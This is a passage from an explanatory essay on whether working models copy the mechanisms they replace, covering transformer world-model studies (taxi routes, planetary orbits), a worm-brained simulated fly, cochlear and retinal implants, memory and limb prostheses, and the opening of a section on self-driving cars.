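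They therefore used a stricter test, called sequence compression. If two routes have reached the same corner and share a destination, any sequence of turns that is legal after one is also legal after the other. A network with a perfect map would accept the same continuations for both and score 1. They also tested detours, replacing some of the network's chosen turns with random legal ones and checking whether it still produced a valid route.

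| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The researchers then drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes as often as the network made mistakes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan, so they concluded that the network had an incoherent map and wasn't just making occasional random errors.

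Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, they found an accurate map inside the same random-walk network. They averaged the network's internal activity over many visits to each intersection to get a characteristic pattern for each one. For 99.6% of intersections, they could use these patterns to identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time.

They also tested whether the network used the patterns. With the taxi one move from its goal, they subtracted the pattern for its real position and added the pattern for another intersection one move from the goal in a different direction. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the move that would have been right from the false position. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of trials when they inserted patterns for random intersections. To test the streets, they inserted an intersection's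 pattern, gave the network a move, and looked at which pattern grew most. For 76.6% of streets, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network made illegal moves because it sometimes misidentified its position on this map. It has to store patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in far fewer dimensions, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal only there. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. The signal becomes especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such situations made up only 0.1% of those in training, but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the strange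 map.

This explanation also weakens the earlier control, in which Vafa and colleagues scattered errors at random. The network's errors came from confusing particular intersections in particular circumstances, so they could make a messier map than the same number of random errors.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so weak position signals don't explain all the failures. It would also matter little to a passenger whether a taxi got lost because its map was wrong or because it misread the map.

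The defence applies only to the network trained on random walks. In the other two, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, and almost every detour ride failed, so Vafa and colleagues seem to have been right about those two. The random-walk network had about 39 times as much training data as the one trained on shortest routes, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the network trained with altered street lengths had about 14 times as much data as the shortest-route network and did no better with detours. Random walks include many turns that an efficient driver would never make, so they contain far more information about what happens after a wrong turn.

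### Planets without Newton

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn Newton's law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

A high R² is easy to get in this task because planets move little between observations. Assuming a planet stays where it is gives a squared error about 650 times smaller than guessing the average position on its orbit. But the transformer's error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays still, so it had learned how planets move.

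To see whether it had learned why, the researchers retrained it to give the force on a planet, which Newton's law says is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then retrained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. They did this with five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain distance at all. A simple method that worked from the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law every time.

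The network may not have contained five strange laws, because a formula search has to return a formula even when the answers it is given follow no simple rule. Still, the comparison shows that the right law could be found, and that training on orbits hadn't prepared the network to find it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues could recover the coordinates only roughly from the codes it learned, with an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions this badly will struggle to calculate distances and the forces that depend on them.

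Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates. They added noise to the earlier positions during training so that the networks would learn to tolerate their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions each network could see. Newton's law needs only two of them if the time step Δt is short:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

In this formula, r(t) is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. A linear probe recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 from a network that could use only two positions. From a network that could use 100 positions, it recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first network calculated forces, as Newton did, and the second fitted a curve to the whole orbit, as Kepler did.

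The Keplerian network also made better predictions. Small errors in two positions can distort a calculation of the force, but they matter less when a network fits an ellipse to 100 points. A company that wanted only to predict undisturbed orbits would choose the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian one would do better in situations unlike its training data, which would include a spacecraft firing its engine.

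The rebuttal by Liu and colleagues is weaker than it may appear. They chose a window of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they gave every sun the same mass. In the original experiment, the sun's mass varied. A network that sees only two positions couldn't have solved that problem, because two positions give a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, which is needed to work out an unknown mass. Liu and colleagues do show that a transformer can represent the right force when its design makes that easy, so the original failure doesn't reveal a general limit of transformers.

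### A worm's brain and a fly's body

The Othello, taxi and planet networks had to learn about an environment, but a dispute over simulated flies concerns the mechanism being replaced. Early in 2026, Eon Systems, a neurotechnology company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video in which the brain appeared to control a fly's body in a virtual world. According to Human Progress, Eon had connected a model of the fly's brain, based on its connectome, to a simulated body called NeuroMechFly, and "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" drove several behaviours.

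That last claim is hard to check. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Eon also trained a neural network with deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts. Eon hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the fly's walking comes from its wiring and how much from the trained network.

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had started a related project a few months earlier. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, she and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx* (2026), in which they gave a simulated fly the brain of a worm. The worm, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons and no legs. Their model works in a loop:

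1. The fly's body has 148 sensor signals, which give the angles of its legs and body and how fast they are changing.
2. A fixed random mixture of these signals goes to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. It takes no account of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else.
3. The signals spread through the worm's network. The number of synapses between two neurons determines the strength of each connection, and the sending neuron's neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits.
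4. An artificial network called the motor decoder turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's six legs.
5. A physics simulator moves the body, and the loop starts again.

Brunton's team trained only the motor decoder, rewarding it for making the simulated legs move like those of real flies the researchers had recorded. The worm's wiring and the connections from the fly's sensors stayed fixed.

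The fly walked with joint movements and leg coordination close to those of the recorded flies. Brunton's team support this with a video and plots of joint angles, but give no numerical score. They consider the model biologically meaningless because worms move by wiggling, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has neurons in total.

They think the worm's network works as a "reservoir", a fixed network that turns incoming signals into a rich mixture from which a trained network can extract what it needs. In simplified form,

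x(t + 1) = f(W x(t) + W_in u(t)),  a(t) = g_θ(x(t)),

where u is the signals from the fly's sensors, x is the activity of the worm's neurons, and a is the commands to the legs. The connections W and W_in are fixed, and training changes only the decoder's parameters θ. As the legs step, their sensors send a repeating signal through the worm's network. The decoder needs only to learn which commands should follow each stage of the cycle, and many other networks in place of W might serve just as well.

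The eLife reviewers agreed that the field needed a warning of this kind, but they criticised the evidence. Brunton's team assert, without testing it, that a randomly connected network would work as well as the worm's. The first reviewer asked them to replace the connectome with a random network, shuffle its connections, or try some other simple system. The other two pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the worm's wiring might have supplied a useful rhythm that the decoder adapted to six legs. The third reviewer suspected that the worm's network would be much harder to use for something like visual navigation.

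Despite these objections, a single worm-brained fly that walks realistically is enough to show that realistic walking doesn't prove that a model works like a fly's brain. But because the controls are missing, we don't know whether the worm's wiring contributed anything. A shuffled network would walk equally well if the details of the wiring were irrelevant to the task, and badly if they were useful. eLife still lists the preprint as unrevised, so neither control has been added to the published version.

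The experiment also can't show that Eon's fly brain contributed nothing. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Without details of Eon's methods, he couldn't tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, accepted part of the criticism. He said it was fair to call the result "not a full blown copy of a fly", and preferred the terms "digital twin" or "embodied model".

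The third reviewer also asked how Brunton's team would have recognised a meaningless model if they had put a fly's brain in it and connected the sensors correctly. One answer is to remove the trained part and see what the wiring does without it. The Transmitter's *Long sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* describes how Brunton and other colleagues did this with a simulated fly connectome. They stimulated descending neurons, which carry signals down from the brain, and some of these made motor neurons fire rhythmically without any training. The researchers didn't know many of the neurons' properties, so they tried a range of plausible values, and a large majority of the simulations gave similar results. Most descending neurons produced no rhythm, and the strongest rhythm came from DNg100, which biologists already knew makes flies walk forward. This is much better evidence about the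 fly's mechanism than a realistic gait, because no trained decoder could have supplied the rhythm.

The sphinx is an encouraging result for a device that only has to walk, because it walked without anything resembling a fly's brain. But its decoder learned by controlling a detailed model of the fly's body, under the same simulated physics the researchers used to judge its walking. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think a controller can do without accurate information about the body and the ground.

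### When a test misses the mechanism

A researcher can miss a mechanism by looking for it in the wrong form. Li and colleagues first used simple linear probes on their Othello network to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. These probes were wrong about roughly a fifth of the squares, and only more complex ones found the board reliably. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg instead used linear probes to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these worked well. The network had represented the board simply, but from the point of view of the player about to move.

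Vafa and colleagues cite such cases as a reason to test how a network behaves on new tasks instead of probing its internals. But behaviour can also mislead, as the taxi network's strange map did. The most convincing results come from changing a suspected mechanism and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted, as researchers did with the Othello board and the taxi's position. This requires a good guess about what to change. Liu and colleagues knew to look for forces and ellipses only because physicists had already discovered both.

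Tests of large language models are even harder to interpret, because researchers often have access only to the answers. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's position at 450 points in time and the force on it at ten of them. The models had to predict the remaining forces, and mostly did badly. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force. All three models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they may have done badly because they did not connect the law to the task. Newer models might do better.

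The 2024 work included a puzzle about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. The researchers also gave it two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible and checked whether it accepted the same further statements after each. It did much worse on this test, with a compression score of only 0.21. This failure is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the question, but the inconsistent answers still don't show what was happening inside the model.

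Results from small artificial worlds may understate or overstate how well larger systems learn the worlds they are trained on. Training a network only to predict the next turn does little to make it learn more about a city than that task requires. A system trained on many tasks might learn a better map, as Wentworth's theorem about varied problems suggests. But Manhattan's streets never changed in these experiments, and every turn led to exactly one place. Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that more complex worlds may require further abilities. Even in this simple world, a larger network isn't necessarily more reliable. Beckmann and colleagues found that a much narrower version of the taxi network avoided illegal moves on 96.7% of rides, compared with 91.5% for the large one, although both had learned accurate maps.

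## Clinical and laboratory evidence from prosthetic devices

The simulated fly could walk with a worm's brain because a decoder learned to use the worm's signals. The brain of a person with a prosthesis can likewise spend months learning to use whatever signals the device supplies, so the results of prosthesis experiments measure the device and its user together. These experiments are still useful for studying mechanistic fidelity, because engineers can vary how closely a device copies the part it replaces and measure how well people hear, see or walk with it.

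### Speech through three bands of noise

A healthy cochlea sorts sound by frequency with about 3,500 inner hair cells, while a cochlear implant typically has 12 to 22 electrodes. The implant's processor splits sound into frequency bands and measures each band's envelope, the slow rise and fall of its loudness. Each envelope sets the strength of the electrical pulses at one electrode. The processor discards most of the fine structure, the faster vibration within each band. Current also spreads from each electrode to nerve fibres near its neighbours, so a patient has fewer usable channels than electrodes.

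Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1994), in *Speech recognition with minimal spectral cues*, imitated this loss of detail with recorded speech. They split the speech into a few bands, extracted each envelope by removing the negative half of the wave and smoothing the rest, and used it to control the loudness of a band of noise. The listener heard

y(t) = e₁(t) n₁(t) + e₂(t) n₂(t) + …,

where e₁ is the envelope of the first band of speech and n₁ is noise covering the same frequencies. The result sounds like a harsh whisper.

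Listeners with normal hearing tried to identify 16 consonants, 8 vowels and the words in simple sentences. According to the full results, published in 1995, they recognised speech very well with only three bands. Two bands gave them more than 90% of the information about voicing, which distinguishes "b" from "p", and manner, which distinguishes "b" from "m".

In 1996, Shannon, Zeng and Wygonski noted that implants produce "highly unnatural" patterns of nerve activity, yet users do fairly normally on tests of how they hear changes in sound over time. One explanation for the three-band result is that understanding speech depends mainly on such changes. Loizou and Dorman disagree in *The role of temporal and spectral cues in speech recognition*. They think a few channels can give reasonable frequency resolution, presumably because a listener can compare the loudness of the bands. If they are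 right, an implant still needs to sort sound by frequency, as the cochlea does, but only coarsely.

Three bands are enough only for speech in quiet. In 2001, Lendra Friesen, Shannon and colleagues tested 19 implant users and five people with normal hearing on speech in background noise. The people with normal hearing, who listened to simulated implant speech, kept improving as the researchers added bands, up to 20. The implant users stopped improving at about seven or eight, even when they had more electrodes.

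Music is harder still. If eight channels divide the range from 200 to 8,000 hertz into equal musical intervals, each spans about eight semitones, so a whistled tune can move up and down several notes without leaving one channel. Many implant users can follow a song's rhythm but struggle to recognise a familiar melody when the rhythm is removed.

In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable can turn "mother" into "horse". Ten native speakers who listened to Mandarin as bands of noise still identified about 80% of the tones, whether they heard one band or four, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four tones. Loudness and duration also vary with tone, so the envelope carries some of the information that the missing pitch would have supplied. However, getting one tone in five wrong is a serious handicap in conversation, and real implants often deliver less information than these simulations.

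### What the brain can relearn

Suppose a healthy ear turns a sound s into a pattern of nerve activity h(s), and the brain has learned to interpret such patterns with a rule g. An implant produces a different pattern, d(s). On the first day, the patient hears normally only if g(d(s)) is close to g(h(s)), so the implant's signals must resemble the ear's in the respects that g depends on. With practice, the brain may learn a new rule, g′, that works for the implant's patterns. Then d(s) can be very unlike h(s), as long as it differs between any two sounds the patient needs to tell apart. If two notes produce the same d(s), practice cannot help the patient distinguish them using the implant's signal alone.

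Stuart Rosen, Andrew Faulkner and Lucy Wilkinson tested this kind of relearning in 1999. An implant's electrodes reach only part of the way into the cochlea, so they usually send sounds to nerve fibres that once carried higher frequencies. The researchers simulated this for people with normal hearing by shifting four-band speech upwards in frequency. The listeners identified 64% of the words in sentences when the four-band speech was unshifted, but about 1% when it was shifted. After nine 20-minute practice sessions, they identified 30% of the words in shifted speech.

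Three hours of practice therefore closed nearly half the gap, with no change to the simulated device. An engineer who tested the device only on the first day would conclude that it was nearly useless, while testing it only after training would lead them to underestimate how much the shift mattered.

In *Extending, Changing, and Explaining the Brain*, Chirimuuta (2013) explains that an implant user's auditory cortex has to adapt because the device supplies far fewer frequency channels than the ear. For children born deaf, implantation works best before the age of two, when the brain is most able to change. Adults who lose their hearing have the advantage of already knowing a language, so they can use context to guess a word they half hear. A speech-recognition program connected to the same electrodes would need training to gain either advantage.

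### A chip in place of photoreceptors

Geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration, destroys photoreceptors in the centre of the retina and leaves a blind patch in the middle of the visual field. Many of the retina's other neurons survive. The PRIMA implant replaces the missing photoreceptors with a silicon chip two millimetres square. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, and a projector sends the image to the chip as near-infrared light. The chip's 378 pixels turn the light into electrical pulses that stimulate bipolar cells, the neurons that normally receive signals from photoreceptors.

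*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 38 people with an average age of 79. Of the 32 people tested after a year, 26 could read at least ten more letters on a standard eye chart with the glasses than they could before surgery. The average gain was 24.5 letters and the largest was 59. Without the glasses, the participants' average eyesight was unchanged. Half of the 38 had at least one serious adverse event, and most of these events occurred within two months of surgery and soon resolved.

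The trial had no control group, and Science Corporation, which designed and helped to fund it, analysed the data. The gain in letters also depended heavily on the camera, which let participants magnify the image up to 12 times. When the researchers projected test shapes directly onto the chip without magnification, average acuity was only 20/417, meaning participants had to be 20 feet away to see detail that a person with standard vision can see from 417 feet. That is the limit set by the size of the pixels and, according to Holz and colleagues, about what the participants' remaining peripheral vision could achieve.

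The chip let 30 of the 32 participants see light in the area that had been blind, which magnification alone could not do, and they kept their natural vision around it. But the trial didn't include people who used magnifying glasses without an implant, so it can't establish how many of the extra letters required the chip. Holz and colleagues cite an average gain of about 12 letters for other low-vision aids, such as telescopes and magnifiers.

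Learning may explain part of the result too. After six months, 20 of 35 participants had gained at least ten letters, and the average gain was 16. Both figures were higher after a year, although nobody had replaced the chips. The participants may have become better at using the zoom, or their brains may have adapted to the signals. The trial doesn't separate these possibilities. It also found no improvement on a questionnaire about how impaired vision affected participants' lives, though 27 of the 32 said they could read letters, numbers or words at home. Holz and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may not have been sensitive enough for people with such poor vision.

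*Decoding network-mediated retinal response to electrical stimulation* (Ho, Shmakov and Palanker, 2020) examined how unnatural such signals are. Palanker was also a senior author of the PRIMA trial. The researchers fitted models to recordings from the retinas of four healthy rats and four with degenerated photoreceptors, to predict when individual ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, would fire. For natural vision, the correlation between predicted and actual firing was about 0.6. For electrical stimulation, it was about 0.15 in both kinds of retina. The electrical responses of the degenerated retinas were about as noisy as natural responses would be with 78% of the spikes moved to random times.

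This noise mattered surprisingly little. Ho and colleagues built a decoder to identify patterns from the combined activity of many cells, and its accuracy depended mainly on how many cells responded. Electrical stimulation activated fewer cells than natural vision, but repeating the same stimulus allowed the decoder to make up for this. The need for repetition might explain why patients in the first PRIMA trial took about four seconds to identify a letter, while people with normal sight take less than half a second. At 30 flashes a second, four seconds gives the brain about 120 flashes to combine. That delay is workable for reading but too long for tasks like catching a ball.

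### Adding the retina's own code

Sheila Nirenberg and Chethan Pandarinath tried to make an artificial retina's signals more natural. In *Retinal prosthetic strategy with the capacity to restore normal vision* (2012), they argued that researchers had focused too much on packing in more electrodes. In their system for blind mice, an encoder calculated how healthy ganglion cells would respond to an image, and a transducer made the mice's ganglion cells fire in that pattern. The transducer relied on optogenetics, which uses genes to make neurons respond to light.

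HealthDay reports that the resulting firing patterns matched those of normal retinas and that the mice could follow a moving stimulus. Following a moving pattern is largely a reflex, which leaves less room for learning than reading letters does, so the experiment is good evidence that a signal resembling the natural one can help before a brain has had much chance to adapt.

The encoder had to match the retina's output much more closely than its mechanism. It had to produce the right spikes for each image, but its computer could do so without simulating photoreceptors or chemical synapses. Nirenberg and Pandarinath had applied for a patent on the system. NewYork-Presbyterian's *An Artificial Retina with the Capacity to Restore Normal Vision* (August 2012) announced that they had also worked out the code of the monkey retina and hoped to test a device in people soon. A convincing human test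 would compare the same implant in the same patients with the encoder on and off.

PRIMA gets some of the same benefit from its placement. The chip stimulates bipolar cells, so the surviving retina still processes the signal before sending it to the brain. An older implant, Argus II, stimulated ganglion cells and passing nerve fibres directly, which distorted the spatial layout of the scene. The best acuity that Holz and colleagues cite for Argus II is about 20/1260. But Argus II had only 60 electrodes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of natural processing.

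*Precise control of neural activity using dynamically optimized electrical stimulation* (2024) describes a laboratory system that chooses a rapid sequence of simple electrical pulses so that a decoder can reconstruct an image as accurately as possible from the cells' responses. In tests on macaque and rat retinas, it did much better than the usual method of making the current stronger wherever the image is brighter. The pulses don't have to reproduce the timing of natural vision, because later stages of visual processing respond slowly enough to blend them.

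The choice between copying the neural code and letting the brain learn a new one is partly a choice about how much training the patient will need. *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* (2026) argues that the adult visual cortex can learn to use coarse artificial signals even after decades of blindness, but that more natural signals reduce the amount it has to learn. Even if both claims are true, a patient might prefer a cruder implant with safer surgery.

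### Predicting spikes in the hippocampus

A memory prosthesis has to supply signals to neurons whose activity no engineer can interpret as simply as a sound or an image. Berger's artificial hippocampus, which he developed with Dong Song, Robert Hampson and others, relies on the fitted formula that Koene cited. In the hippocampus, signals pass from a region called CA3 to another called CA1. The model predicts when a CA1 neuron will fire from the recent spikes of many CA3 neurons. In simplified form,

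w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t), and the neuron fires when w(t) ≥ θ.

Here u is the combined effect of the incoming spikes, calculated with the Volterra expansion. The term a is the after-effect of the neuron's own recent spikes, ε is noise, and θ is a threshold that loosely resembles a real neuron's.

*Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (Serruya, 2017) explains that the researchers used such models to find firing patterns that accompanied successful performance on a task. They then delivered those patterns as electrical pulses to the same places in the brain. In rats, this improved memory and restored some of it after a drug had disrupted the hippocampus.

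Hampson, Song and colleagues reported the first human results in 2018, from a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. Each patient saw an image and later had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation based on a model fitted to that patient improved short-term memory by 37% and performance on a later retention test by about 35%.

A 2024 experiment by Brent Roeder and colleagues, with 14 patients, was less encouraging. They used a related model to find a fixed stimulation pattern for each category of image, and tested whether stimulation helped patients remember images in that category. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for every decline. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, performance changed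 in 37.9% of combinations, with more than four improvements for every decline.

These sessions were short, so the patients' brains had little time to learn a new code. But their hippocampi were still working, and the pulses were added to the tissue's own activity. A model accurate enough to help the tissue may be far too inaccurate to replace it. The human experiments are evidence that the model can aid memory, but they don't test whether it can replace the tissue, as Koene's argument requires.

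Researchers once connected the motor neurons of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a small robot and fitted equations to the way the tissue turned inputs into outputs. They could then replace the tissue with the equations. Serruya warns that such equations may fit the training conditions too closely and fail to reproduce what the tissue could do in other conditions. The hippocampal model could have the same problem outside a picture-memory test.

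### Legs with and without power

A passive prosthetic foot stores energy in a carbon-fibre spring when the wearer steps on it, and returns some of that energy as the foot leaves the ground. In a natural ankle, the calf muscles also add energy at push-off. Hugh Herr, an MIT engineer and double amputee, designed a powered ankle to supply that added energy.

In 2012, Herr and Alena Grabowski tested the powered ankle on seven people who had lost a leg below the knee. Compared with their usual passive feet, it reduced the energy they used to walk by 8% on average and raised their preferred speed by 23%. On both measures, they did not differ significantly from seven people without amputations. Herr had founded the company that made the ankle.

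Roberto Quesada, Joshua Caputo and Steven Collins found in 2016 that increasing a prosthetic ankle's push-off did not by itself reduce the energy people used to walk. After six practice sessions, six people with below-knee amputations walked on a treadmill with an experimental ankle. The researchers varied its push-off from the level of a passive foot to twice that of a natural ankle and kept its other mechanics constant. None of the participants did better at the higher settings.

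The two experiments are compatible, since a commercial ankle differs from a passive foot in more than the strength of its push. But the second experiment isolated push strength, and matching the natural ankle more closely in that respect had no measurable benefit. The timing of the push or the way the wearer uses it may matter more.

In 2024, Herr's group reported a trial of a prosthetic leg that involved surgery on the wearer's own muscles. Muscles in a natural leg work in pairs. When one contracts, it stretches its partner, and sensors in both help the brain judge where the joint is. A standard amputation separates the pairs. Surgeons working with Herr's group reconnect them inside the remaining part of the leg, and electrodes read the muscles' activity to control a motorised ankle.

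The trial compared seven people who had received this surgery with seven similar people who had received a standard amputation. The surgery restored only about 18% of the muscle feedback in an intact leg. Even so, the people who had it reached a top walking speed with the powered ankle that was 41% faster than the other group's and matched that of people without amputations. They also adapted better to slopes, stairs and obstacles. The researchers didn't assign people to the two kinds of surgery at random, so some of the difference may have come from other differences between the groups.

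Here the wearer's nervous system got back a small part of the information it was used to, although the device became no more like an ankle. It also did most of the control, because the prosthetic ankle followed the wearer's muscles throughout each step instead of running its own walking program. The result is therefore good evidence for restoring natural feedback to a person, but weak evidence about how well a motor controller would control walking on its own. In 2025, Herr's group reported a powered knee attached directly to the thigh bone and connected to reconstructed muscle pairs, but only two people had received the complete system.

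### Natural and simple touch

An artificial hand can provide a sense of touch by stimulating the nerves in the arm or the part of the brain that receives their signals. The simplest method makes the stimulation stronger as the fingers press harder. Natural nerve activity instead peaks in a burst when the skin first touches something and another when contact ends, with less activity in between. A biomimetic pattern is designed to reproduce features of the natural signal, such as these bursts.

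Simple stimulation can help a great deal. In 2021, Sharlene Flesher and colleagues tested it with one paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his brain. The stimulation to his brain grew stronger as sensors in the robotic hand measured more force. His median time to pick up and move an object fell from 20.9 seconds without stimulation to 10.2 seconds with it.

Biomimetic patterns have a clearer advantage when researchers ask how touch feels. In a 2025 paper, Taylor Hobbs and colleagues compared the two methods in three people with spinal cord injuries. A device pressed on a part of the hand that still had feeling, and the participant decided which kind of brain stimulation felt more like that pressure. A simple biomimetic pattern on a single electrode felt more like real touch for 32% of the electrodes tested. A more detailed pattern spread over several electrodes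 did so for 75% of the electrode groups tested.

A more natural feeling doesn't always improve performance. In 2018, Giacomo Valle and colleagues stimulated the arm nerves of two amputees. Varying the frequency of the pulses to imitate natural nerve activity felt more natural, but varying their strength helped the participants judge force more accurately. Combining the two methods did both well. Two participants are too few to show how common this trade-off is, but the result gives designers a reason to measure how natural the touch feels separately from dexterity.

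The brain doesn't adapt to every mismatch either. Max Ortiz-Catalan and colleagues studied three people for whom touching something with one artificial finger felt like a touch elsewhere on the missing hand. In 2020, the researchers reported that the sensations hadn't moved even after long-term daily use, although the users could see which finger was touching an object. In the earlier notation, some parts of g seem to stay fixed, and a designer has to match them.

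### What a working prosthesis is evidence of

Philosophers of neuroscience have argued about whether a working prosthesis can help explain the brain. Carl Craver took a sceptical view in 2010. He calls a prosthesis "affordance valid" if it can replace the natural part in the larger system, regardless of how it works. It is phenomenally valid if its inputs and outputs match those of the natural part, which is close to output fidelity, and mechanistically valid if its parts, activities and organisation match too.

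Craver argued that success by the affordance standard implies neither of the other two. Chirimuuta quotes him as calling this "a blessing for engineers, and a mild epistemic curse for basic researchers". A runner's carbon-fibre blades, for example, let her run, though they don't work like legs. The inputs to motor prostheses also aren't exactly the signals that would normally move a limb.

In *Simulation experiments in bionics*, Datteri (2009) asked when researchers could learn something about a body part from the prosthesis that replaced it. His main example was an experiment on how a lamprey keeps itself upright. Neurons in the lamprey's brain send signals down the spinal cord, and its body rolls in response. The experimenters cut this path and mounted the animal on a motorised platform. A computer read the neurons' activity and tilted the platform according to a rule that the experimenters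 thought the missing path followed. When they tilted the lamprey, the combined system brought it upright again, so they concluded that their rule was right.

If the lamprey's brain had adapted to the platform, however, it could have learned to balance with a wrong rule, and its success would reveal little about the original path. Datteri therefore required that the rest of the animal stay unchanged. He also required that the connection cause no uncontrolled disturbance and that the device follow the rule under test.

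Chirimuuta objects that the first requirement would exclude most research on brain–computer interfaces, which use brain activity to control a device. These interfaces work because the brain changes. She quotes Andrew Schwartz, who trained monkeys to feed themselves with a robotic arm and who says, "Our algorithm is not exactly what is going on in the brain". The monkeys' neural signals changed to fit the algorithm more closely. Chirimuuta adds that ordinary experiments change brains too. A volunteer who practises telling faint patterns apart gets better at it, and the neurons involved change, often before recording starts.

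She instead asks what stays the same when the circuits change. She says a model has "organisational validity" if it captures principles that hold across different arrangements of neurons. One such principle is that many neurons control a movement together, and no single neuron is enough. This could be true both when a monkey moves its arm and when it moves a robot, even if different neurons are involved.

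In an experiment by Carmena and colleagues, monkeys first moved a cursor with a pole and then controlled it directly with their brain activity. After the switch, the neurons' activity became less closely related to the direction of movement, even while the monkeys were still moving their arms. The relationship strengthened again as the monkeys improved. Carmena and colleagues inferred that these neurons represent abstract goals as well as the movement and feel of the arm. An experiment that prevented the brain from adapting couldn't have provided this evidence.

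Datteri (2016), in *The epistemic value of brain-machine systems for the study of the brain*, replies that the lamprey and monkey experiments answer different questions. The lamprey experimenters wanted to know about the part they had replaced, so any adaptation elsewhere would have spoiled their inference. Carmena's group wanted to know about the brain connected to the device, and recorded its activity as the brain changed. Datteri says he meant his requirement only for experiments like the lamprey one. He notes that the lamprey experimenters tested the animal straight after connecting it, without training.

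This seems a good answer to Chirimuuta's main objection, though it leaves her idea of organisational validity intact. It also suggests that researchers should check which part of an experiment supports a claimed principle. For example, Chirimuuta cites the view that accurate control of a robotic limb takes around 50 neurons, and acknowledges that other laboratories have managed with fewer. In Carmena's experiment, the comparable estimates came from the stage when the monkeys were still using their own arms, so they are evidence about normal movement but didn't depend on a working prosthesis.

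Datteri also thinks Craver's argument is logically sound but too pessimistic. If a device reproduces a part's inputs and outputs, its inner workings become one possible explanation of how the part works, and if it fails to reproduce them, researchers can rule that explanation out. The lamprey experiment didn't need even a possible explanation, because it aimed only to find the rule relating neural activity to movement.

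Datteri's requirement should also apply to arguments from prostheses about models that must work alone. Cochlear implants and powered legs benefit from a user who adapts, fills gaps from experience, or supplies much of the control, and an emulated brain would have no such user. The lamprey experiment is a closer comparison because the animal had almost no time to adapt. The device needed the right relation between inputs and outputs from the start, but it could still produce that relation with a computer and a motor.

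## Evidence from self-driving cars in experiments and on public roads

A person who wears a prosthesis can learn to make up for its faults, but a driverless car has no wearer to do this. Its software has to respond correctly to the road from the first trip, among people who never agreed to take part in a trial. Engineers have built such software in several ways, which differ in how much they copy from human drivers.

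### How current systems drive

The older design divides driving into stages. Sensing software turns camera images, radar echoes and lidar (laser range-finding) readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and a planner looks for a path that avoids them all and obeys the traffic rules. This design contains an explicit world model, though often a simple one, in which a cyclist may be a box with a speed and a few likely paths. Engineers can read the list of objects, so after a mistake they can find which stage failed. The planner does not have to copy anything from the driver it replaces. The prediction module usually learns from recordings of people driving, walking and cycling, but only because it has to predict how people around the car will move.

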